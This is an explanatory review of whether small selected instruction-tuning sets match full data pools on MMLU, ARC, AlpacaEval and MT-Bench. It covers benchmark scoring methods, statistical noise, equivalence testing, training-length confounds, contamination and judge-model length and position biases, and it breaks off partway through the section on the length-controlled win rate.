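# Do Small Curated Fine-Tuning Sets Match Full Data Pools on MMLU, ARC, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench?

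## What is compared when a small training set is said to match a large one

A large language model usually goes through two stages of training before anyone uses it as an assistant. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of raw text. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with answers until it responds as an assistant would. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it a format for dealing with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and they offered a model tuned on 1,000 hand-picked pairs as evidence. Many later papers have claimed that a few thousand pairs, selected automatically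 from tens or hundreds of thousands, produce as good a model as the whole collection does.

Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but applies it to the answer. For an instruction $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a loss that, written out token by token, is

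$$L = -\big[\log P(y_1 \mid x) + \log P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the instruction and the answer so far. A token assigned probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less probable tokens add more. The instruction's own tokens are normally left out of the loss. The formula does not take into account whether an answer is true or helpful. The model learns to imitate whatever answers the set contains, which is why the choice of examples might matter.

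Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, state the selection problem in terms that much of this literature shares. There is a pool $X$ of instruction-answer pairs. A selection method $\pi$ picks a subset of $m$ pairs from it, where $m$ is the budget, and the best method is the one whose subset produces the best model:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi Q\big(S_\pi^{(m)}\big)$$

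A typical pool is Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), a set of 52,000 instructions with answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples for under $500. $Q$ is the quality of the trained model, in practice a benchmark score. The formula compares methods at one fixed budget and does not include the full pool, so the claim that a subset is the best of its size is separate from the claim that it matches the full pool.

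Papers most often use four benchmarks as proxies for $Q$. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions on academic and professional subjects. ARC is a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, and papers usually report results on its harder "Challenge" part, which has 1,172 questions. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended prompts and measures how often a judge model (a strong language model) prefers the tested model's answer to a reference answer. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and a judge model grades the replies from 1 to 10. MMLU and ARC are knowledge benchmarks, which have fixed right answers, while AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are preference benchmarks.

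### Three comparisons under one word

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*, call a comparison "inner" if it compares a model trained on the subset with the same model trained on other data from the pool, and "external" if it includes other teams' models. They also complain that the field has no uniform standard. Inner comparisons should be split further, because the other data may be the whole pool or a subset of the same size.

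In the literal sense, a small training set matches a large one when a model trained on it scores the same as the same base model trained on the full pool. A tie means that the discarded examples were not needed to reach that score. It does not show that the selection method helped, because the pool may be so repetitive that any few thousand pairs would do, or the benchmark may hardly respond to instruction tuning. The survey reports results for LLaMA-7B and Alpaca on a scale where 1 means as many wins as losses against the full-pool model. Training on 5% of the pool chosen by a difficulty score reached 1.04, while a random 5% reached 0.9. The chosen subset did better, but the random one was only 0.1 below parity.

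To credit the selection method for a result, one needs a random baseline, which is the same base model trained on a random subset of the same size. The pool and budget are then equal, and if the training settings are too, any difference in scores comes from the choice of examples or from noise. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) drew three random subsets for each configuration, and for most pools they redrew any that overlapped by more than 30% with a method's own picks. Beating a random subset doesn't show how close a method comes to matching the full pool. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which of two responses follows an instruction, they found that both the chosen and the random subsets did worse than the full dataset.

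Comparison with another team's released model answers a more practical question, namely whether a given score is within reach on little data. It cannot say why. The other model may have a different base, different source data, different training settings, or further training on human preferences. Liu and colleagues make a claim of this sort when they report matching released models with less than a tenth of the data; their finding that 3,000 chosen examples did about as well as all 300,000 is a full-pool comparison. Their own tables show how little the external kind can establish about selection. On the base model Mistral-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Zephyr trained on 200,000 examples scored 5.32 on MT-Bench. Ten thousand *random* examples from Liu and colleagues' pool scored 5.89. A twentyfold saving was available, on this benchmark, with no selection at all. (On AlpacaEval the order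 was reversed, 75.1% for Zephyr against 56.9%, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the released checkpoint was not Zephyr's best.)

### How far a score moves by chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions someone might have asked, so its score carries a sampling error. For right-or-wrong items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The error is largest at a score of 50%, which gives these figures in percentage points:

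| Benchmark | Items | Standard error | 95% interval, one score | 95% interval, difference of two independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | ±0.8 | ±1.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.5 | ±2.9 | ±4.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | ±4.9 |

In the AlpacaEval row, each prompt counts as either a win or a loss. Diddee and Ippolito used only 300 of the prompts to save money, which raises the standard error to 2.9 points.

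These widths show whether a gap between two scores is larger than the noise. Wang and colleagues tabulate one result in which LLaMA-7B scored 39.8 on MMLU after training on 20% of Alpaca and 41.6 after training on all of it. If both models answered the full test, that 1.8-point gap is larger than the noise, but the same gap on ARC-Challenge would be well within it.

The formula does not apply to MT-Bench, whose scores are grades on a ten-point scale, but with only 80 questions its average score is still imprecise. If grades had a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the standard error would be about 0.22 points. The second turn of each question reduces this error less than a new question would, because the two turns are related. Miller recommends computing the error over groups when items are grouped in this way.

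There is a cheap way to do better. Two models that take the same test tend to find the same questions hard, and one can analyse the difference question by question. The standard error of the paired difference is

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. At a correlation of 0.5, the interval for a difference on ARC-Challenge shrinks from ±4.0 to ±2.9 points. But this takes the answers to individual questions, and a reader who has only two averages from a table is stuck with the wider interval.

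Pairing does not remove the noise that comes from training, because all of these formulas take the two trained models as given. The score shifts when a model is retrained with another random seed, which changes the order of the examples among other things, or on another random subset. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), the random baselines are averages over three runs, each with newly drawn data, while every other setting has a single run. This is a sensible use of limited computing time, but it leaves the seed noise of the chosen subsets unmeasured. Reported standard errors may be too small even before this noise is counted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises 2026 work in which Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

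### Why a tie is not yet a match

A non-significant difference between a subset and the full pool does not show that the two perform equally. The difference may be negligible, or the test may have been too small to find it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes treating such results as evidence of equality as a common mistake in science generally. If a non-significant difference counts as a match, a match is easier to achieve on a smaller benchmark. For example, suppose a judge would prefer the full-pool model 55% of the time over unlimited prompts. In a head-to-head comparison on 300 prompts, a standard significance test would miss that preference more often than not.

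These comparisons lack a margin of equivalence, which is the largest difference one is prepared to ignore, declared before the experiment. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests. Equivalence can be claimed only if one test rules out that the subset is worse by the margin or more and the other rules out that it is better by the margin or more. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval and describes a one-sided version, non-inferiority, in which only the lower bound counts. Non-inferiority seems the better fit for data selection, because it doesn't matter if the small set performs better.

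Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions such a test needs for models compressed to save memory. The number depends on how often one model answers a question correctly and the other doesn't. At the 14% disagreement typical of compressed models on MMLU, a margin of ±2 points takes 2,164 questions and a margin of ±1 point takes 8,656, if the true difference is zero. MMLU is large enough for either. At the same rate of disagreement, ARC-Challenge could support a margin no tighter than about 2.7 points. Two models trained on different data may well disagree more than a model and its compressed copy do, so data-selection comparisons would probably need more questions for the same margin. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none declared a numerical margin.

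A round number may be a poor choice of margin. If instruction tuning as a whole moves a benchmark score by two points, a two-point margin is useless there, because the untuned base model could also pass.

### Examples, epochs and updates

The size of a training set is not the length of the training. An epoch is one pass through the set. Within an epoch the training program takes the examples in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once per batch; each adjustment is an update. The number of updates is therefore examples times epochs, divided by batch size. Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs in batches of 32. Stanford's published recipe for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model was 3 epochs in batches of 128. Swapping the two recipes shows how much they matter:

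| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 32 | 469 |
| 52,000 | 3 | 128 | 1,219 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 128 | 23 |
| 52,000 | 15 | 32 | 24,375 |

When each set is trained with its own recipe, 52 times the data means only 2.6 times the updates. The ratio is somewhat larger for the model Zhou and colleagues used, because they picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 156 to 313 updates. Using one recipe for both sets could produce a winner for reasons that have little to do with the data. The large set's recipe gives the small set only 23 updates, which may be too few to teach the model much, while the small set's recipe trains on the large set for 20 times as many updates as Stanford used and repeats every answer 15 times.

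Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, trained Llama-2-7B on two sets of 1,000 examples, LIMA's and the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, under 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and epochs. Which set came out ahead depended on these settings, with the Alpaca set ahead under at least five combinations and LIMA under at least two. Training for 3 epochs gave clearly worse models than training for 15, yet seven of the ten earlier studies they list for this model and set size had used 3. The small set was probably undertrained in those studies, which would make it look worse than it is.

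The comparison can also be biased against the large set, because a small set can beat a large one through repetition alone. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models for 51,200 updates of one example each and varied the number of distinct examples. On tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning, Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. The 400 examples were drawn at random, so selection doesn't explain the gain. Much of the gap seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers. It finished only 24% of its attempts after one epoch on the large set, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs on fewer examples. The study didn't test on MMLU, ARC, AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, and its training answers were long chains of reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those benchmarks.

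More epochs are not always better. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tuned models on data from four companies' own tasks. They found that beyond about two epochs, the loss on held-out examples rose, judged quality did not improve, and general instruction-following got worse. New examples did lower the loss. No single epoch count is fair for all training sets.

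Researchers can give small and large training sets the same number of updates, or they can tune the training settings separately for each set size. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) does both. Its subsets of 1,024 to 8,192 examples all get 1,024 batches of 16, so the model sees the smallest set 16 times and the largest twice, and each size has its own learning rate. The researchers tuned that rate on random subsets, which puts their own selection method at a slight disadvantage. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* instead fixes two epochs and an effective batch size of 128, so 10,000 examples get about 156 updates and a set ten times as large gets ten times as many. If a full-pool model wins under those rules, its score alone doesn't show whether the extra data or the extra training helped. Diddee and Ippolito acknowledge that they did not tune their full-dataset model optimally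 for each pool, so the full-dataset model might have scored higher than a subset that appears to match it.

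## How MMLU and ARC are scored and how far fine-tuning moves them

A knowledge benchmark can distinguish a model tuned on a subset from one tuned on the full pool only if instruction tuning changes the score. On MMLU and ARC, tuning usually changes the score by a few points, and part of that change comes from practice with the question format.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Every question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert accuracy at roughly 89.8%. They wanted to measure knowledge acquired in pretraining, so they gave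 models at most five worked examples per subject.

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced ARC, a set of 7,787 science questions from school tests for grades 3 to 9. Nearly all have four options, and a few have three or five. Two simple programs were used to sort the questions. One searched a large web corpus for a sentence stating an answer, and the other chose the option whose words most often occurred near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and the other 5,197 became ARC-Easy. A question about what a barometer measures went into ARC-Easy because "barometer" and "pressure" often occur together. ARC-Challenge includes a question about which property of a mineral can be determined by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs more often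 near "hardness". A question's place in ARC-Challenge shows that it was hard for these two programs from 2018, which is only loosely related to how hard it is for a language model.

### From probabilities to a mark

Evaluation code has to turn a model's next-token probabilities into a choice among the options. There are three common ways to do it.

The original MMLU code gives the model a prompt that shows the question and its four options and ends with "Answer:". It then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest as the model's answer, even if some other token is more probable.

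A second method scores the text of each option, and researchers call it cloze scoring. The prompt contains only the question. The code puts each option in the answer's place and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Longer options contain more tokens and so tend to get lower sums, which favours short answers. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, describe several corrections, two of which are

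$$s_{\text{char}}(a) = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{\text{number of characters in } a} \qquad s_{\text{pmi}}(a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

where $a$ is the option and $q$ the question. The second formula measures how much the question raises the option's probability, so a phrase that is common anyway gets no credit for being common. Dividing by the number of tokens is also possible, but EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* gives a reason against it: two models that cut text into tokens differently would get different scores for identical probabilities. Cloze scoring has a limitation that no correction removes. It cannot deal properly with an option such as "none of the above", because the model never sees the other options.

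In the third method, the model writes an answer and a program looks for the letter in it. HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite, uses this method (Stanford CRFM, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, 2024). It is the closest to how people use an assistant, but a model that can identify the right answer gets no credit if it fails to write the letter.

One MMLU question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the right answer is A. The probabilities below are invented to show how the scoring methods can give different results on it.

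| Option | Characters | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the text | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4. | 38 | 0.21 | −11.4 | −0.30 |
| B. only in the presence of insulin. | 32 | 0.17 | −12.8 | −0.40 |
| C. via hexokinase. | 15 | 0.06 | −9.0 | −0.60 |
| D. via monocarbylic acid transporters. | 35 | 0.04 | −21.0 | −0.60 |

The letter method selects A, which is scored as correct. The uncorrected text method selects C, the shortest option, which is scored as wrong. Dividing by length makes A the selected option again. Suppose the most probable next token after "Answer:" is "Glucose", with probability 0.30, and the model goes on to write that glucose enters through GLUT4. A program that accepts only a letter marks this wrong, although the model has given the right answer.

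Few-shot prompts reduce such accidents. The evaluator puts several answered questions before the test question, so the model has a pattern to continue. MMLU normally uses five examples. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with five and about 37.7% with none. The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, used 25 examples for ARC.

### Same test, different code

In 2023 the Open LLM Leaderboard listed a much lower MMLU score for LLaMA-65B than Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. The original MMLU code gave the model 63.6% and HELM gave it 63.7%. EleutherAI's code, which the leaderboard used, gave it 48.8% because it then compared the probability of each option's letter and full text together. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by four points under EleutherAI's code but lost by about seven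 or eight under the other two. EleutherAI's code has since switched to the original method.

ARC scores vary even more. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested base models on ARC-Challenge without examples, once with cloze scoring and once with lettered options. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% with cloze scoring to 72.4% with lettered options, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, which is about what guessing would score. Averaging MMLU scores over questions rather than subjects also changes the result by several points, according to Biderman and colleagues, and papers often don't report which method they used.

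Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model. Gu and colleagues found published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama-2-7B ranging from 43.2 to 53.7. On MMLU, the same base model scored 41.3 when Biderman and colleagues tested it with no examples in the prompt, and 46.87 in a data-selection paper that used five. That 5.6-point gap is nearly as large as the biggest gain the data-selection paper reports from instruction tuning.

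### Why tuned models stay near their base

Instruction tuning adds little to the text a model has already been trained on. Meta pretrained Llama-2-7B on about 2 trillion tokens. A set of 10,000 instruction examples averaging 300 tokens each would contain 3 million tokens, or about one for every 670,000 tokens of pretraining. Few of those examples are likely to state a fact that MMLU tests and the base model lacks.

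However, knowing a fact and picking it from a list are partly separate skills, and tuning can improve the second. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model on the same facts in several formats during pretraining. The model became competent at completing a sentence with the fact after about 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after about 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions after 868,000. If training had stopped between the first two points, the model could have completed sentences with facts that it couldn't yet reliably pick out on a multiple-choice test.

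Fine-tuning may also change calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence was up to 24 points away from its accuracy. Letter scoring depends only on which of the four letters has the highest probability, so a model's calibration can improve without raising its score.

A model's willingness to answer affects its score only when the scoring code reads generated text. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces HELM results in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 37% on the subject Human Sexuality. It scored 94% after Gema, Leang and colleagues removed the questions with errors. Errors alone can't explain the gap, since even the worst subject had them in only 57% of its questions. Refusals are a more likely cause, and a training set that makes a model more or less inclined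 to refuse could change this kind of score without changing what the model knows.

### When the training data look like the test

The main evidence that fine-tuning can raise MMLU scores substantially comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which compared 56 base models. Those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones with the same pretraining compute. Fine-tuning every model on the same set of roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, taken from the training sets of other benchmarks, eliminated this lead and raised some older models from chance level by more than ten points. Tuning on 64,000 such questions also reduced the model size needed to score above chance from about that of Pythia-6.9B to that of Pythia-410M.

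Those 100,000 questions might have taught the older models facts, so a second experiment, on the untuned models, is more telling. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored these models on MMLU by the cloze method, the newer models' lead was again small and not statistically significant. The newer models had no clear lead on ARC, which the leaderboard already scored by the cloze method. When the researchers rewrote ARC with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU with lettered options. This suggests that the newer models were mostly just better at multiple choice. The researchers call this "training on the test task", as distinct from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions get into the training data.

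Any MMLU gain from a selected subset may therefore come from better examples or simply from more multiple-choice questions. A full pool has the same kind of advantage if it includes many such questions and the selection method discards them, as a method that favours long answers probably would.

### Instruction Mining

Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, report one of the most useful tables for seeing how small these movements are. Their method predicts how good a training set is without training on it. They tuned Llama-2-7B on 129 different mixtures of 1,000 examples, measured each model's loss $L$ on answers written by GPT-4, and fitted a formula to the results:

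$$\log L \propto 0.0274 - 0.0078\,\text{Rew} + 0.4421\,\text{Und} - 0.3212\,\text{Nat} - 0.1520\,\text{Coh}$$

All four ratings come from automatic scoring models. Rew is a general quality score, and the others rate how understandable, natural and coherent an answer is. Data with a lower predicted loss counts as better. Oddly, more understandable answers have a higher predicted loss, perhaps because the ratings overlap and the regression cannot fully separate their effects.

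Cao and colleagues applied the formula to 100,000 examples from OpenOrca, a set of answers generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ran the resulting models through the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests:

| Model | Examples | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | none | 46.87 | 53.07 |
| Selected | 10,000 | 49.89 | 56.66 |
| Random | 10,000 | 49.02 | 54.78 |
| Selected | 40,000 | 52.60 | 54.44 |
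| Random | 40,000 | 51.16 | 54.78 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 125,000 | 51.03 | 53.24 |
| StableBeluga-7B | 600,000 | 52.71 | 56.31 |

Fine-tuning on 10,000 random examples raises the MMLU score by 2.15 points, compared with 3.02 for 10,000 selected ones. The 0.87-point difference is within the ±1.2 points of sampling error for two independent scores. At 40,000 examples, the advantage of selection is 1.44 points, slightly outside that range. Quantity matters more than selection here, since 40,000 random examples beat 10,000 selected ones by 1.27 points. However, the models also trained longer on the larger sets, making about 938 updates on 40,000 examples and 234 on 10,000 at the paper's settings of three epochs and batches of 128.

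The order is different on ARC. The 10,000 selected examples score highest, ahead of StableBeluga, which has sixty times as many. At 40,000 examples, the selected set scores slightly below the random one. Cao and colleagues remark that ARC accuracy tends to fall as the data grow, but in their table this trend rests on a single 2.2-point drop in the selected sets, and the two random sets have the same score. Every gap in the column is within the ±4 points of sampling error on ARC-Challenge, so the scores don't reliably rank these training sets.

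The table has no baseline trained on the full pool of 100,000 examples. StableBeluga is another team's model, so finishing 0.11 points behind it on MMLU is a match with an outside model, not with the full pool. The table also has no row for the 2,532 examples that Cao and colleagues present as the best subset. Their headline gain of 4.93 points over the base model is for the 40,000 selected examples and is an average over four tests. More than half of that gain comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. At 10,000 examples, the random set has a higher four-test average than the selected set, 58.74 against 58.65.

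Practice with the format may explain part of the MMLU gains. OpenOrca derives from FLAN, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list among the collections built partly from benchmark training data, and Llama-2-7B is one of the older models that gained most from such practice. Because the leaderboard scores MMLU by option letter and ARC by option text, this practice should help on MMLU and do little on ARC. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Testing the same models on ARC with lettered options would check it directly.

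In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the model tuned on 2,532 examples imitated GPT-4's answers to MT-Bench questions better than the one tuned on 90,000 selected examples, with a loss of 0.699 compared with 0.735. MMLU scores, however, kept rising up to 40,000 examples. Cao and colleagues suggest that question-answering tests and measures of interaction with people capture different things.

### Wrong keys, leaked questions and the ceiling

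Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions have errors. Some questions have no correct option or several, some refer to a missing equation, and some have the wrong letter in the answer key. In Virology, 57% of the checked questions had an error, and in Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry more than 20% did.

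Removing the faulty questions moved Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place in Virology to a tie for first, but only 43 questions remained, so a single question separates 93% from 91%. The errors probably have little effect on a comparison of two training sets across all of MMLU. If they favour neither model, they shrink a true gap of 3 points to about 2.8.

Faulty questions would favour a model that had memorised the answer key. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, Gema and colleagues found that models agreed with the official answer at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, which they take as possible evidence of memorisation. If test questions leaked into the pretraining data, every model built on the same base was exposed to them, so the leak shouldn't favour the subset or the full pool. A leak in the fine-tuning pool could favour the full-pool model, because it trains on all the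 leaked questions and the subset may omit them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite earlier work that found small amounts of benchmark data in Alpaca.

Both tests are too easy for the strongest models of 2026. Hugging Face replaced all of its leaderboard's tests in 2024, and *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives MMLU's errors as one reason. A model that answered every sound MMLU question correctly and missed every faulty one would score about 93.5%. The 7-billion-parameter models in most selection studies score well below that, so they have room to improve, but newer base models gain little even from fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of several, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth. On such a model, a subset and its full pool may tie on MMLU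 because neither can raise the score.

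## How AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are scored and how answer length sways them

AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores reflect the judge model's preferences as well as the tested model's ability, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. This matters for data selection because training on a selected subset can lead a model to write longer answers than training on the full pool would, most obviously when the subset is chosen by keeping the longest answers.

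### From answers to a score

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from several older instruction datasets. PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the documentation of the benchmark's software, describes the scoring:

1. The tested model answers every prompt. A fixed reference model has already answered the same prompts.
2. For each prompt, the software puts the two answers in random order and asks the judge model which is better.
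3. A verdict for the tested model counts as 1 and a verdict for the reference as 0. Identical answers count as 0.5.
4. The average over all prompts, as a percentage, is the win rate.

The first version of AlpacaEval used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference model and GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. It also scores each prompt by the probability the judge gives to the tested model's answer being better, instead of counting a full win or loss, so a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a win.

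In MT-Bench's usual form, GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a reference model's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post with every sentence starting with A. The score is the average of the 160 grades. When grading the second turn, GPT-4 sees the whole conversation, because it sometimes failed to locate the earlier reply when the two turns were in separate prompts.

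When grading answers to ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 tests. The wrong answers misled it even on problems it could solve by itself. Failures fell to 3 in 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had first worked out independently.

A score from either benchmark depends on the judge, and an AlpacaEval score also depends on the reference model it compares against. Alpaca-7B, which Stanford tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, has a win rate of 26.5% in the first version of AlpacaEval. Its win rate is 2.6% in version 2.0 (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*), mainly because GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger opponent than text-davinci-003. Falcon-7B-instruct has 2.1% and Guanaco-7B has 2.9%. When small models score this close to zero, two training sets that produce noticeably different models might differ by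 only a fraction of a point.

Scores reported as "AlpacaEval 2.0" can be computed in different ways. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, computes only the raw win rate, while the official leaderboard uses the length-controlled win rate by default. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, partly to cut the cost by about 90%. Its scores are therefore not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

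Changing the judge can change an MT-Bench score by more than most differences between training sets do. *CyclicJudge* (2026) had several models grade one another's MT-Bench replies and measured how far each judge's grades were from the panel's average. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every model below the panel's average, by 1.04 and 1.14 points respectively for the small Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, another benchmark in the study, so subtracting a fixed correction for each judge would not make the scores comparable.

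### How often judges agree with people

The usual argument for judge models is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the MT-Bench answers of six models, and collected about 3,000 votes. Among votes that named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers swapped places. When Zheng and colleagues counted these reversals as ties and included all votes, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, compared with 33% for guessing.

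The 85% also includes easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against an untuned LLaMA-13B. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. A model trained on a good subset and one trained on the full pool are likely to be closely matched. Random disagreement makes two models look more alike than they are. If a judge disagreed with people at random on 30% of prompts, a model that people preferred 55% of the time would have a win rate of 52%.

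AlpacaEval's developers collected four human votes on each of about 650 pairs of answers. Their GPT-4 judge matched the majority vote 69.2% of the time, while a single person matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority 62.2% of the time. In pairs that differed by more than 30 characters, the judge chose the longer answer 68% of the time and people did so 64% of the time. The PyPI documentation suggests that the human preference for longer answers may reflect how the crowd workers did the task rather than what people want. Either way, a judge can agree well with these votes and still have a strong length bias.

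Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 for three biases. To measure position bias, they generated two similar answers to each first-turn question with GPT-3.5 and had each model judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Position bias is the easiest of the three to handle. An evaluator can run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, or randomise the order as AlpacaEval does. The bias doesn't arise when the judge grades one answer at a time.

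One test of verbosity bias used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 added a reworded copy of the list to the top of each answer, making it longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%. This shows that GPT-4 can usually recognise plain repetition. It is weaker evidence of how GPT-4 judges answers padded with true but unnecessary detail, which are probably closer to what a model learns to write from long training examples.

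The evidence for self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself 25 points more, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the bias existed. If it does, it could affect data selection when the pool contains GPT-4's answers, because a model tuned on them may learn a style that a GPT-4 judge rates more highly.

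Newer judges still have these problems, although they differ more from one another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but still rewarded answers that were longer because they were complete. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve judges with human labels. In most of its breakdowns, a majority of the judges preferred the longer answer more often than people did. According to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), models that judge answers about images are swayed more by verbosity than by position.

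### The regression behind the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues set out to estimate what AlpacaEval's win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the reference's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } m) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

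Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the reference model and $x$ the prompt, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

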